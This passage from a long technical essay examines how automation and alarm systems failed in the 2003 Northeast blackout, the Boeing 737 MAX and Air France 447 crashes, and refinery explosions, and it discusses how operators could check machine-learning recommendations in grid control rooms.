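MISO had two other ways to learn that Harding–Chamberlin was out. The breakers' signals reached its control room, but the software displayed them as changes to individual breakers, and an operator had to look up which line they belonged to. MISO also had a tool for monitoring groups of important lines, but it took its list of outages from a data exchange that some companies updated only once a day, so it still listed Harding–Chamberlin as in service. NERC concluded that, with current data, the tool could have shown by 15:10 that losing a second line, Hanna–Juniper, would overload a third. Hanna–Juniper failed at 15:32. MISO discovered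 the loss of Harding–Chamberlin that evening, after the blackout.

FirstEnergy's lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, the first at only 44% of its rated load. A working model would not have predicted this, because contingency analysis compares flows with ratings and has no information about trees. It could still have shown that the grid was no longer N-1 secure, and the rules required FirstEnergy to restore that security within 30 minutes.

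Knowing about an overload did not guarantee a useful response either. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility, recognized an overload on the Star–South Canton line at 15:35 and asked PJM to reduce power transfers by 350 MW. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators spent time confirming that this one was needed, and the line tripped for good at 15:41. The Task Force calculated that the reduction would have had little effect anyway. To relieve the lines, FirstEnergy needed to cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron.

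### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

FirstEnergy's measurements stayed accurate all afternoon, and its computers kept sending them to MISO and AEP. But the alarm software, which compared the measurements with limits and alerted the operators, failed. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The program then stalled while processing an alarm event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. Its programs moved to a backup server, as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Some screens now took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. The strip charts, on which pens plot quantities such as total demand on moving paper, showed flat lines because each pen held its last valid value. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

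Both server failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer support staff. They restarted the main server, and by 15:08 the startup diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm process was running but still frozen. The support staff hadn't told the operators about the server failures, and NERC notes that they had no formal procedure for doing so. They also didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in, and didn't learn that the alarms weren't working until an operator told them at 15:42.

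By then only a complete restart of the system would have fixed the fault. The staff discussed this with the operators and decided against it, because the grid already seemed precarious and a restart would have left the control room with even less to work with for an unknown time. The decision was reasonable at 15:42, but a restart would have been much less risky at 14:15, when all the major lines around Cleveland were still in service.

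### The callers

Meanwhile, people outside the control room could see that something was wrong. At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line, which FirstEnergy shared with AEP, touched a tree, tripped and automatically reconnected. AEP called five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and had no record of the event. At 14:51 they discussed the call with some concern but did not pursue it.

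AEP called again at 15:19 to say that its equipment had confirmed the trip. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he saw no problem because he had received no alarms. An AEP technician at the substation verified the event, but a minute after the call AEP decided to treat its own fault-recorder data as a "fluke" and look into the relays. FirstEnergy's confidence may have influenced AEP, or AEP may have doubted an odd reading.

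The calls came faster from about 15:35. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike, and other plants and control centers reported disturbances. FirstEnergy's operators began to think something was wrong, but they thought the problem was on somebody else's system. When MISO called at 15:36 to discuss what would happen if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, neither side realized that it had been out for four minutes.

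A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line short-circuit through a tree but reported it as Eastlake–Juniper, an error that made the report easy to dismiss. When the operator checked Eastlake–Juniper, his display correctly showed power flowing on it, so checking the exact claim only added to the confusion.

At 15:42 one operator told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating. As far as the investigators could find, he did not tell the operators around him. By 15:45 operators in the control room recognized that the Star–South Canton line was out. But when PJM called at 15:56 to say that the Sammis–Star line was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it and suspected that AEP had lost some major equipment.

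At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line tripped and the cascade began. The Task Force judged that from about 15:46 the only remaining remedy, which nobody tried, was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and that even this may have been too late. Its simulations suggest that a smaller cut before 15:41 would have kept the line in service.

### Why silence passed for good news

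FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn about changes and decide which data to look at. They had no map board, a wall-sized diagram of the main lines and plants that many control rooms used, and their data was spread over many nested screens, so watching it all continuously was not practical. Relying on alarms was sensible as long as the alarm system worked.

An alarm system can be silent because nothing is wrong or because it has failed. The Royal Majesty's position alarm was silent because it was comparing a calculated position with a copy of itself, while FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped running. Both groups took the silence as evidence that nothing was wrong, and FirstEnergy's operators trusted it over real measurements from AEP.

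The silence was itself abnormal, though. NERC says that on a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in the roughly 90 minutes before the operators suspected a fault. If 40 had arrived at random over that period, a 10-minute stretch would have passed without an alarm about once in 85 times, and a 20-minute stretch about once in 7,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than that, but by 15:00 the quiet was strong evidence of a fault. People are poor at noticing when something fails to happen, particularly when it is usually a nuisance, but a computer can detect the absence with a timer.

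Engineers call this arrangement a heartbeat. The alarm program sends a short signal at a fixed interval, say every ten seconds, and a separate program, the watchdog, sounds an alarm if the signal does not arrive. With a limit of one minute, a watchdog would have warned FirstEnergy at about 14:15, 50 minutes before the first of its major lines failed. NERC concluded that if the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have used the supervisory displays, which still worked, to find the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line soon after it happened, and would have been more receptive to their callers.

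The heartbeat must come from the part of the program that handles alarms, because a separate part could keep sending it while the alarm handling is stuck. FirstEnergy's startup diagnostics had the same weakness, since they established that the process was running but not that it was doing anything. A heartbeat that the program can send only after finishing a round of work is better. A test alarm is better still. The system injects it as if it came from a substation and then checks whether it appears on the operator's screen, which also tests the links on either side of the program.

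A watchdog must keep running when the system it monitors fails. One installed on FirstEnergy's main server would have stopped when that server went down at 14:41, although it would have had 27 minutes before then to report the earlier alarm failure.

### What changed afterward

NERC named the lack of any check on the alarm processor as the first cause of the blackout, ahead of the trees. In February 2004, it required every operator to have at least five days of emergency training a year, with realistic simulations. The Task Force wanted operators and computer staff to train for automation failures too, and asked for independent annual tests of control-room software. MISO finished its estimator and put it into full operation. FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace its system.

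In 2003 the reliability rules were voluntary. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties, and Congress did so in 2005. One of the later rules addresses both of the day's failures. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that companies that operate transmission lines need an "alarm process monitor", such as a heartbeat or watchdog program, that keeps working if the alarm processor stalls. An earlier draft of the rule called for an "independent" monitor. NERC removed the word, so the monitor may be part of the same computer system as the alarm processor, as long as the two cannot fail together. That is cheaper, but each company has to judge which failures the two might share.

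The same standard requires companies to set criteria for the quality of the estimator's results and to show that quality to the operators. The criteria can include whether the program converged and how far its results differ from live readings. Companies must also flag doubtful data, such as a reading that has not changed for too long or was entered by hand. A frozen value like those on FirstEnergy's strip charts should now appear in a different color or with a warning mark.

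When the estimator fails today, the operator must first find out whether the data or the model is at fault, as MISO's analyst had to at 12:15. The remedies in the NERC document include correcting the company's own data, switching to another source, entering values by hand and calling whoever supplies the reading. Much still depends on judgment. NERC's *Real-time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021) lists questions for companies to ask themselves, including how they tell a data problem from a model problem and when they can no longer rely on the estimator. If a company answers these questions in advance, its operators don't have to work them out during a failure.

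NERC tracks trends in control-room software failures from the events that companies report. Counts from different years may not be comparable, because a revised reporting standard took effect in April 2019. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018–2020* warns that the revision may have changed how companies treat partial losses. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (June 2026) announced new guidance on a SCADA failover event, a switch from one set of control-room computers to another. FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program went through such a switch at 14:41 on the day of the 2003 blackout.

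### Machine-learning advice in the control room

Grid companies now want software that recommends actions as well as showing the state of the grid. In mid-2024, a working group of CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, completed a technical brochure on machine learning in grid operation. The brochure presents the technology partly as an answer to data overload and the growing mental load on operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, predicts that "ML-powered decision support systems" will give operators recommendations in real time, so that they can decide faster at critical moments. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, describes generative AI as the next in a line of control-room tools that began with the slide rule, and notes that even ordinary weather can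 set off many alarms.

These mostly describe what the tools could do, not whether operators catch the bad recommendations. Faster decisions leave operators less time to catch them.

Unlike many other users of machine learning, grid operators can test its advice in a physics simulation before they act on it. Finding a good combination of switching actions among thousands is hard, but simulating one proposed combination takes only one more run of software that the control room already has. A tool can therefore use any method to propose an action, and operators can use contingency analysis to reject the proposal if it would overload a line.

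That check has the same weakness as MISO's tools. If the simulation starts from the same state estimate as the recommendation, an error in the estimate will affect both. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, one is out of service but still in service in the model. Suppose each line can carry 280 MW, and a tool recommends sending another 60 MW along this route. The recommendation passes the simulation because each line would carry 130 MW, and either could carry the full 260 MW if the other failed. In reality, the one working line would carry all 260 MW, and if it tripped, the route could carry no power.

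An operator could catch this by comparing the estimate with the raw meter on the surviving line, which reads 200 MW when the model shows 100. The estimator's bad-data test may have discarded that reading, so the display should keep rejected readings visible, at least for the lines that a recommendation affects. The operator could also call the company at the other end of the line to find out which figure is right. AEP supplied this kind of independent measurement three times on August 14.

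Unusual conditions call for a different check. A display can at least warn operators when demand, temperature or the set of lines in service is outside the range of the model's training data. Kroposki's slides give 57 gigawatts as a typical winter peak in Texas and 67 as an extreme one. In the storm of February 2021, demand reached 69. A model trained on earlier winters would have had no examples of such a day, when operators would have most wanted advice.

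If a tool that filters or summarizes alarms stalls, or wrongly filters out a message as unimportant, operators can miss an alarm, as they did after 14:14. A heartbeat will reveal a stall but not a filtering mistake, because the program is still running normally. Operators therefore also need the unfiltered list, and need to compare it regularly with the tool's output. Test alarms also help if some of them simulate events that the tool should never suppress, such as the loss of a 345-kilovolt line.

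## Taking control back from automation on the Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners knew within seconds of takeoff that something was wrong, whereas the ships' officers and grid operators had hours to notice. On each flight, one false sensor reading led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crew tried to counteract it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died.

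### Angle of attack, trim and MCAS

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. Increasing the angle adds lift until the air stops following the top of the wing and the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that line up with the airflow. When a reading gets too high, a motor called the stick shaker rattles the pilots' control columns.

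Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators. These are hinged panels on the back of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Holding the elevators away from neutral takes a steady pull or push on the column. To remove that force, the pilot trims the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer. The stabilizer moves through about 17 degrees on the 737 MAX, and a cockpit scale shows its position in units of one degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down trim. Lion Air 610 took off with the stabilizer at 6.6 units.

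The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that they tend to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this with automatic nose-down trim. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand and the flaps, the wing panels that pilots extend for takeoff and landing, were retracted. Boeing first designed it for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones.

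MCAS took its angle of attack from a single vane, although the aircraft had two. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the Lion Air crash, describes two flight control computers, each connected to the vane on its own side. The computers took turns running MCAS from one flight to the next, so a faulty left vane could trigger it on one flight and not affect it on the next.

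### Lion Air 610

An engineer had replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack vane the day before, and the replacement was miscalibrated. From the takeoff run to the end of the flight, it read about 21 degrees higher than the right vane. The computers also use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the captain's displays of both were wrong.

Within 40 seconds of the nose wheel leaving the runway, the captain's stick shaker had started, a takeoff configuration warning had sounded, and messages had appeared showing that the captain's and first officer's readings differed for airspeed (IAS DISAGREE) and altitude (ALT DISAGREE). About two minutes later, the "too slow" and "too fast" markings met on the captain's speed scale, leaving no speed that looked safe.

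All these warnings had the same cause, but none of them indicated what it was. Boeing had specified an alert for this fault, AOA DISAGREE, which should appear when the two vanes differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. The software on the MAX showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

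Boeing reasoned that the alert was supplementary and called for no action by the crew. That is fair for the 11 minutes of this flight, because the alert would have given the crew no information about trim. It would have been more useful to the engineers who worked on the aircraft overnight. They had a troubleshooting procedure for AOA DISAGREE, but they were told only of the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a pressure light. They flushed the air-pressure sensors and cleaned an electrical connector.

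The first officer sought outside measurements by asking the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Only the speed was independent of the aircraft's instruments, because the radar system calculates ground speed from the aircraft's movement. The altitude on a controller's screen comes from the aircraft's own transponder.

MCAS first acted at 06:22:33, when the flaps were fully retracted. It moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for over two minutes, and then retracted them with no recorded discussion of why.

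### Twenty-one corrections and a handover

The captain could stop MCAS at once by pressing the thumb switches on his control wheel, which run the trim motor. The first officer had the same switches. But MCAS started again if the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to trim the aircraft back to neutral each time.

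In KNKT's timeline, MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.25 units per second, while the pilots' switches moved it at about 0.20 with the flaps in. If MCAS runs for m seconds and the pilot then trims back for p seconds, the change over one cycle is

0.20·p − 0.25·m units

To cancel MCAS's nose-down trim, the pilot has to hold the trim switch a quarter longer than MCAS ran. From 06:25:27, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, or about every 15 seconds. It trimmed the nose down for a total of about 96 seconds, and the crew trimmed it up for about 120, almost exactly the ratio needed to cancel it. The captain was keeping the aircraft under control, but this took nearly constant attention.

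Meanwhile the first officer spent about a minute finding the Airspeed Unreliable checklist and then read through it, as controllers assigned the aircraft seven headings in five minutes. At 06:30:48 the captain asked him to take over the controls. The timeline does not record the captain mentioning the trim he had been correcting.

| Time | Movement of the stabilizer | Trim afterward | First officer's pull on the column |
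|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:19 | First officer for 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:36 | First officer for 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
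| 06:31:46 | First officer for 2 seconds | – | – |
| 06:31:53 | MCAS until the recording ends | – | – |

In that minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. He also pulled hard on the column, as most people would when the nose drops. On other 737s, pulling back also stops any nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS could not work if pulling back interrupted it.

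### The same aircraft a day earlier

The same aircraft, with the same newly installed vane, had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before. The stick shaker stayed on for all 96 minutes of the flight, and MCAS activated once the crew had retracted the flaps, but the plane landed safely.

This captain compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own were wrong, and gave control to the first officer, whose displays were good. He then checked both against the standby instrument, which confirmed his judgment. Handing over the controls left him free to think. When he looked down for the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

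The captain treated this as a runaway stabilizer, a known emergency in which the trim motor keeps running. The remedy is to disconnect the motor with a pair of cutout switches between the seats. He did this about two and a half minutes after declaring an urgent problem to air traffic control. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, saw the nose-down trim return almost at once, and switched it off again. This test showed that the automatic trim itself was at fault. The crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

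He reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and the pressure light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. He wrote in his safety report that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer by itself, had been "running to the wrong direction". The next crew did not discuss the aircraft's earlier problems in their briefing, and they could not have learned from the logbook that using the cutout switches was the one action that had worked. According to BAAA, an archive of accident reports, KNKT listed the missing entries among the contributing factors.

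### Ethiopian 302 and the manual wheel

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told operators about the repeated nose-down trim. The FAA's emergency directive of November 7, 2018, instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines' pilots therefore had information that Lion Air's had lacked. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required airlines to pass on the instructions but did not require formal training.

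Shortly after Ethiopian 302 took off, its left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude readings dropped below the first officer's. Once the flaps were in, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of this. MCAS activated again, and he reversed all of the second movement but not the rest of the first. The pilots then talked about the cutout switches and apparently used them.

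The pilots had stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, and the cutout switches had also disconnected the thumb switches they used for electric trim. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the thumb switches working. The fallback was the hand wheel, which turns the stabilizer through cables. Ethiopia's preliminary report records that the first officer tried it and said it was not working.

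The wheel was probably too heavy to turn. The captain was pulling back to keep the nose up, which deflected the elevators upward. Air striking them pressed down on the rear of the stabilizer, behind its pivot, and so tended to tilt it further toward nose down. Anyone turning the wheel the other way had to overcome that load. For a given position of the tail surfaces, the load grows with the dynamic pressure

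q = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed. Going from 250 knots to 340, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, multiplies it by (340/250)², or 1.85. The engines had stayed near takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than that maximum. The crew could have reduced the load by slowing down, or by letting the nose drop briefly while one of them turned the wheel. With a stick shaker warning of a stall and the ground close below, neither would have been an easy choice.

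The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up movements from the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had probably switched the motor back on. A long press of the trim switch could have restored the trim, but both presses were momentary. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

### How fast Boeing expected pilots to respond

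Before an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer has to classify how dangerous each possible failure would be. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", meaning more work for the crew or somewhat less control. Either of the two higher classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have brought stricter design requirements.

The classification depended on what the pilots would do. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used, in line with FAA guidance:

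- Pilots readily recognize an unwanted control input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the force on the column, for example by trimming.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorized.

The NTSB's report does not specify how many seconds "immediately" means. The crew first trimmed nose-up 11 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabilizer on Lion Air 610, and about 12 seconds after on Ethiopian 302. By then MCAS had finished its movement, whereas a pilot who pressed the trim switch after three seconds would have had less than one unit of trim to undo. The memorized procedure calls for the cutout switches, which the Lion Air crew never used. The crew that flew the same plane the day before used them after several MCAS activations,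 and the Ethiopian crew used them after two but apparently moved them back later.

Boeing had tested its assumptions in a simulator, but the test left out most of what the crews faced. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted. They did not simulate a failed vane, so the stick shaker did not activate and there were no conflicting airspeed or altitude readings. Pilots in the test had only one problem to identify, and the moving trim wheel showed them what it was.

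The accident crews had to pick that clue out from several others. The speed trim system also turns the wheel during many normal climbs. Pilots learn about a runaway that runs continuously, but MCAS stopped whenever they pressed the trim switch. The assumption was reasonable for a failure that occurs alone. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that a failure can set off together. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing how pilots will respond.

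### The case against the crews and the case against the design

Those who blame the crews can point out that the switches that stop MCAS worked, and that one crew used them to save the aircraft. The Lion Air captain corrected the trim 21 times without using the switches to cut out the trim motor, then handed control to the first officer without an explanation. KNKT found weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication between the pilots, all of which had already shown up in training. One instructor had noted that the first officer tended to fixate.

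Critics fault the Ethiopian 302 pilots for leaving thrust high, trimming incompletely and reconnecting the trim motor. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB said that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the pilots recover. The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) describes the NTSB's objection after Ethiopian investigators blamed uncommanded inputs from MCAS. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* lists the airline's training among the factors that the NTSB wanted included.

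The two agencies also disagree about what happened to the vane. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked it off, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence. The cause matters for preventing another such failure, but less for judging MCAS, which should have tolerated the loss of a vane from any cause.

The case against the design is that Boeing let readings from one vane trigger movement of a powerful control surface, allowed that movement to repeat without limit, left MCAS out of the flight manual, and removed the pilots' ability to stop it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing then relied on the crew to compensate, based on tests that omitted the accompanying alarms. After 2018, the instructions still relied on a hand wheel that pilots might be unable to turn. The NTSB cites a widely accepted principle that designers should limit the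 consequences of human error, and MCAS made those consequences worse.

The case against the design is stronger. Three crews faced the same kind of false reading within five months, and according to the NTSB, none responded as the safety assessment had assumed. The only crew that landed safely had a third pilot in the cockpit. That crew's success shows that recovery was possible, but not that it was likely enough to rely on. The other two crews made errors that help explain why their flights crashed and the first did not, but a single bad vane should not have put any of the three crews in that position. The NTSB's position is compatible with this view. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in 2019 that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", and the NTSB added that its recommendations did not analyze the pilots' actions.

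### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020, and each part of it addresses a specific failure.

| Failure in the accidents | Change |
|---|---|
| One false reading could activate MCAS | The computers compare both vanes, and MCAS stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps in |
| MCAS activated again after every correction | It activates once for each time the angle of attack rises too high |
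| Repeated movements added up to more than the pilots could hold | A limit on its authority means that the pilots can always raise the nose with the column alone |
| AOA DISAGREE did not work on most aircraft | The alert is standard |
| Pilots had never heard of MCAS or practiced for its failure | Manuals describe it, and pilots train for it in a simulator |
| The hand wheel was too heavy | The wheel is the same, but the checklist notes that slowing down and using both pilots make it easier to turn |

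Two vanes can't show which of them is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the safe response to a disagreement is to turn the system off. The limit on MCAS's authority protects against errors the comparison misses, such as the same error in both vanes. It also depends less on the crew than any of the other changes, because a pilot who takes 12 seconds, or even a minute, to respond still has enough elevator to hold the nose up.

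The 2020 redesign left the false alarms largely unchanged. A bad vane could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed display on its side. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a second set of changes, which addresses this with five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it physically should. For example, a vane should briefly swing to a high value as the nose lifts at takeoff, then return to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high value and stop drawing heater current. When a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and the faulty side.

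These monitors provide a way to tell which of the two vanes is wrong, as a third vane would have. The Lion Air vane, with its constant error of about 21 degrees, should have failed the near-zero check soon after takeoff. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. That is good evidence about known kinds of failure, but it does not show how the monitors will handle a new kind or how often they will reject a healthy vane.

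In case the monitors miss something, pilots can also pull a new switch to silence a false stick shaker. Canada's regulator had insisted on such a switch in 2020 because the noise and vibration make flying harder. The captain of the first Lion Air flight reported that he had trouble communicating over the noise and felt panic and mental pressure.

In late 2026 the change is approved but not yet widespread. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the largest MAX, which introduces the new system, on October 20. That approval set two legal deadlines under the law described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Starting in October 2027, a newly built MAX of any version must have the new system to receive its airworthiness certificate. Airlines may not fly older ones without it after October 2029,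 and until then many crews will fly with the 2020 protections and the old alarms. Boeing has to pay for the changes, according to the FAA's notice to operators, *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

### Air France 447

Comparing sensors and shutting off the automation when their readings disagree solves only part of the problem, because someone then has to fly the aircraft. On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Air France 447 made such a comparison, and about four minutes later it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

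Air France 447 calculated its airspeed from pitot tubes, which face forward and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked them at cruising altitude. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarizes the findings of France's accident investigators, the BEA. The measured airspeeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode called alternate law. The captain had left the two copilots in the cockpit, and one of them pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft.

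The automation had correctly detected that its airspeed readings were unreliable. But the copilots took over a harder task than the autopilot had been doing, because the aircraft was now in alternate law, which lacks the protection against stalling that an Airbus has in normal law. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, an instance of the wider loss of manual skill. The screen listed one failure after another, but no message plainly indicated that the airspeeds were wrong. The BEA concluded that these messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked tubes or find the right procedure, and it recommended studying a dedicated warning for this situation.

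On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot recovered from the stall. The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling. The A330's computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and without valid readings they gave no warning. This makes sense on the ground, where there is too little airflow to position the vanes that measure angle of attack, but engineers evidently did not expect an aircraft to fly that slowly.

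The cutoff also reversed the meaning of the warning. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which is the way out of a stall, the speed could rise above 60 knots and the warning came back. When he pulled up again, it could stop. A pilot trying to work out what was happening would have wrongly concluded that pulling up helped. FirstEnergy's operators also took silence as a good sign, but their alarm system was silent whatever they did. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the BEA recommended a review of stall warnings at very low airspeeds.

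### What a handover must tell the pilot

On the 737 MAX, MCAS kept acting on a bad reading and returned after each override, while the A330's autopilot detected bad readings and disconnected. In both cases, the pilots had to work out the cause from its symptoms. The NTSB also compares the two cases, and it asked the FAA to require diagnostic tools that show pilots which action has the highest priority.

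Pilots most need to know which measurement has failed, because they then also know what they can still trust. The captain who landed the first Lion Air flight began by working out which displays were wrong. An "AOA FAIL" message marked left or right will give the next crew that information without the search. On Air France 447, a message that the airspeeds were unreliable would have suggested the standard response, which is to set a known nose angle and engine thrust and wait. The nose angle and thrust readings were still good, and valid airspeeds came back in about a minute.

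The message should also include what the automation was doing and what it has stopped doing. The Air France copilots had lost their protection against stalling at the moment they took over. The Ethiopian crew disconnected MCAS but were left with the trim it had already applied and no motor to remove it. An override that stops the automation should leave the pilot able to undo what the automation did. Systems that deliberately take control from a pilot to prevent a crash also have to return the aircraft in a state the pilot can manage.

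When a warning system loses its data, it should display that fact instead of going silent. With a "Stall warning unavailable" message, the Air France crew would have known that the silence did not indicate whether the aircraft was stalled. The MAX had the opposite problem, a false warning. A stick shaker driven by a failed vane should stop, and a label should give the reason.

A pilot handing control to another pilot needs to pass on the same information. For five minutes before the captain of Lion Air 610 gave up the controls, he had been holding the trim switch for several seconds about every 15 seconds, and the stabilizer was still in a safe position. The first officer had been reading an airspeed checklist. He needed to hear that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose down and that he had to hold the switch until the column felt light, which the captain could have said in about five seconds.

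## Alarm floods in a refinery and alarm fatigue in hospitals

One faulty vane on the Lion Air aircraft set off several warnings within 40 seconds. In a refinery, where each vessel feeds the next, one upset can set off hundreds. On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion.

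An alarm flood in a refinery can consist largely of true alarms that arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. In hospitals, most of the alarms nurses hear need no action. People in both places can miss an important alarm, but the remedies differ.

### A closed valve at Milford Haven

An electrical storm had disturbed the refinery that morning. While the operators tried to steady the plant, pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas to a flame. The line could not withstand the liquid, and a pipe broke.

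According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system indicated that the valve was open when it was shut. The crew at Three Mile Island had the reverse problem, believing that an open valve was shut. HSE also found that the control-room screens gave no overview of the process. An overview that showed the flow into the vessel next to the flow out could have exposed the error. An operator who has to look up the two flows on separate screens, between alarms, may never compare them.

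HSE also criticizes the attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. A shutdown is the usual fallback in a refinery, but it is expensive and has its own risks, so operators have reasons to put it off. Operators who are busy acknowledging alarms also have little time to consider it.

Four years later, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a professional body, Longford's operators routinely ignored alarms and had little choice but to do so. They normally received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and during one incident they received 8,500, or about 12 a minute.

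### How many alarms one operator can handle

The process industries have two main guides to alarm design. According to the control-system maker ABB, EEMUA, a British association of companies that use engineering equipment, published guideline 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from an industry group called the IChemE Safety Centre, compares their limits.

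Both set a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console, on the grounds that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. Two alarms in ten minutes is "sub-optimal" on the guide's scale, and anything above that is poor. During an upset, the limit is ten alarms in any ten minutes. A higher rate counts as a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

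Real plants have been far above these limits. The Energy Institute's note compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures from Matrikon, a company that sells alarm-management software:

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
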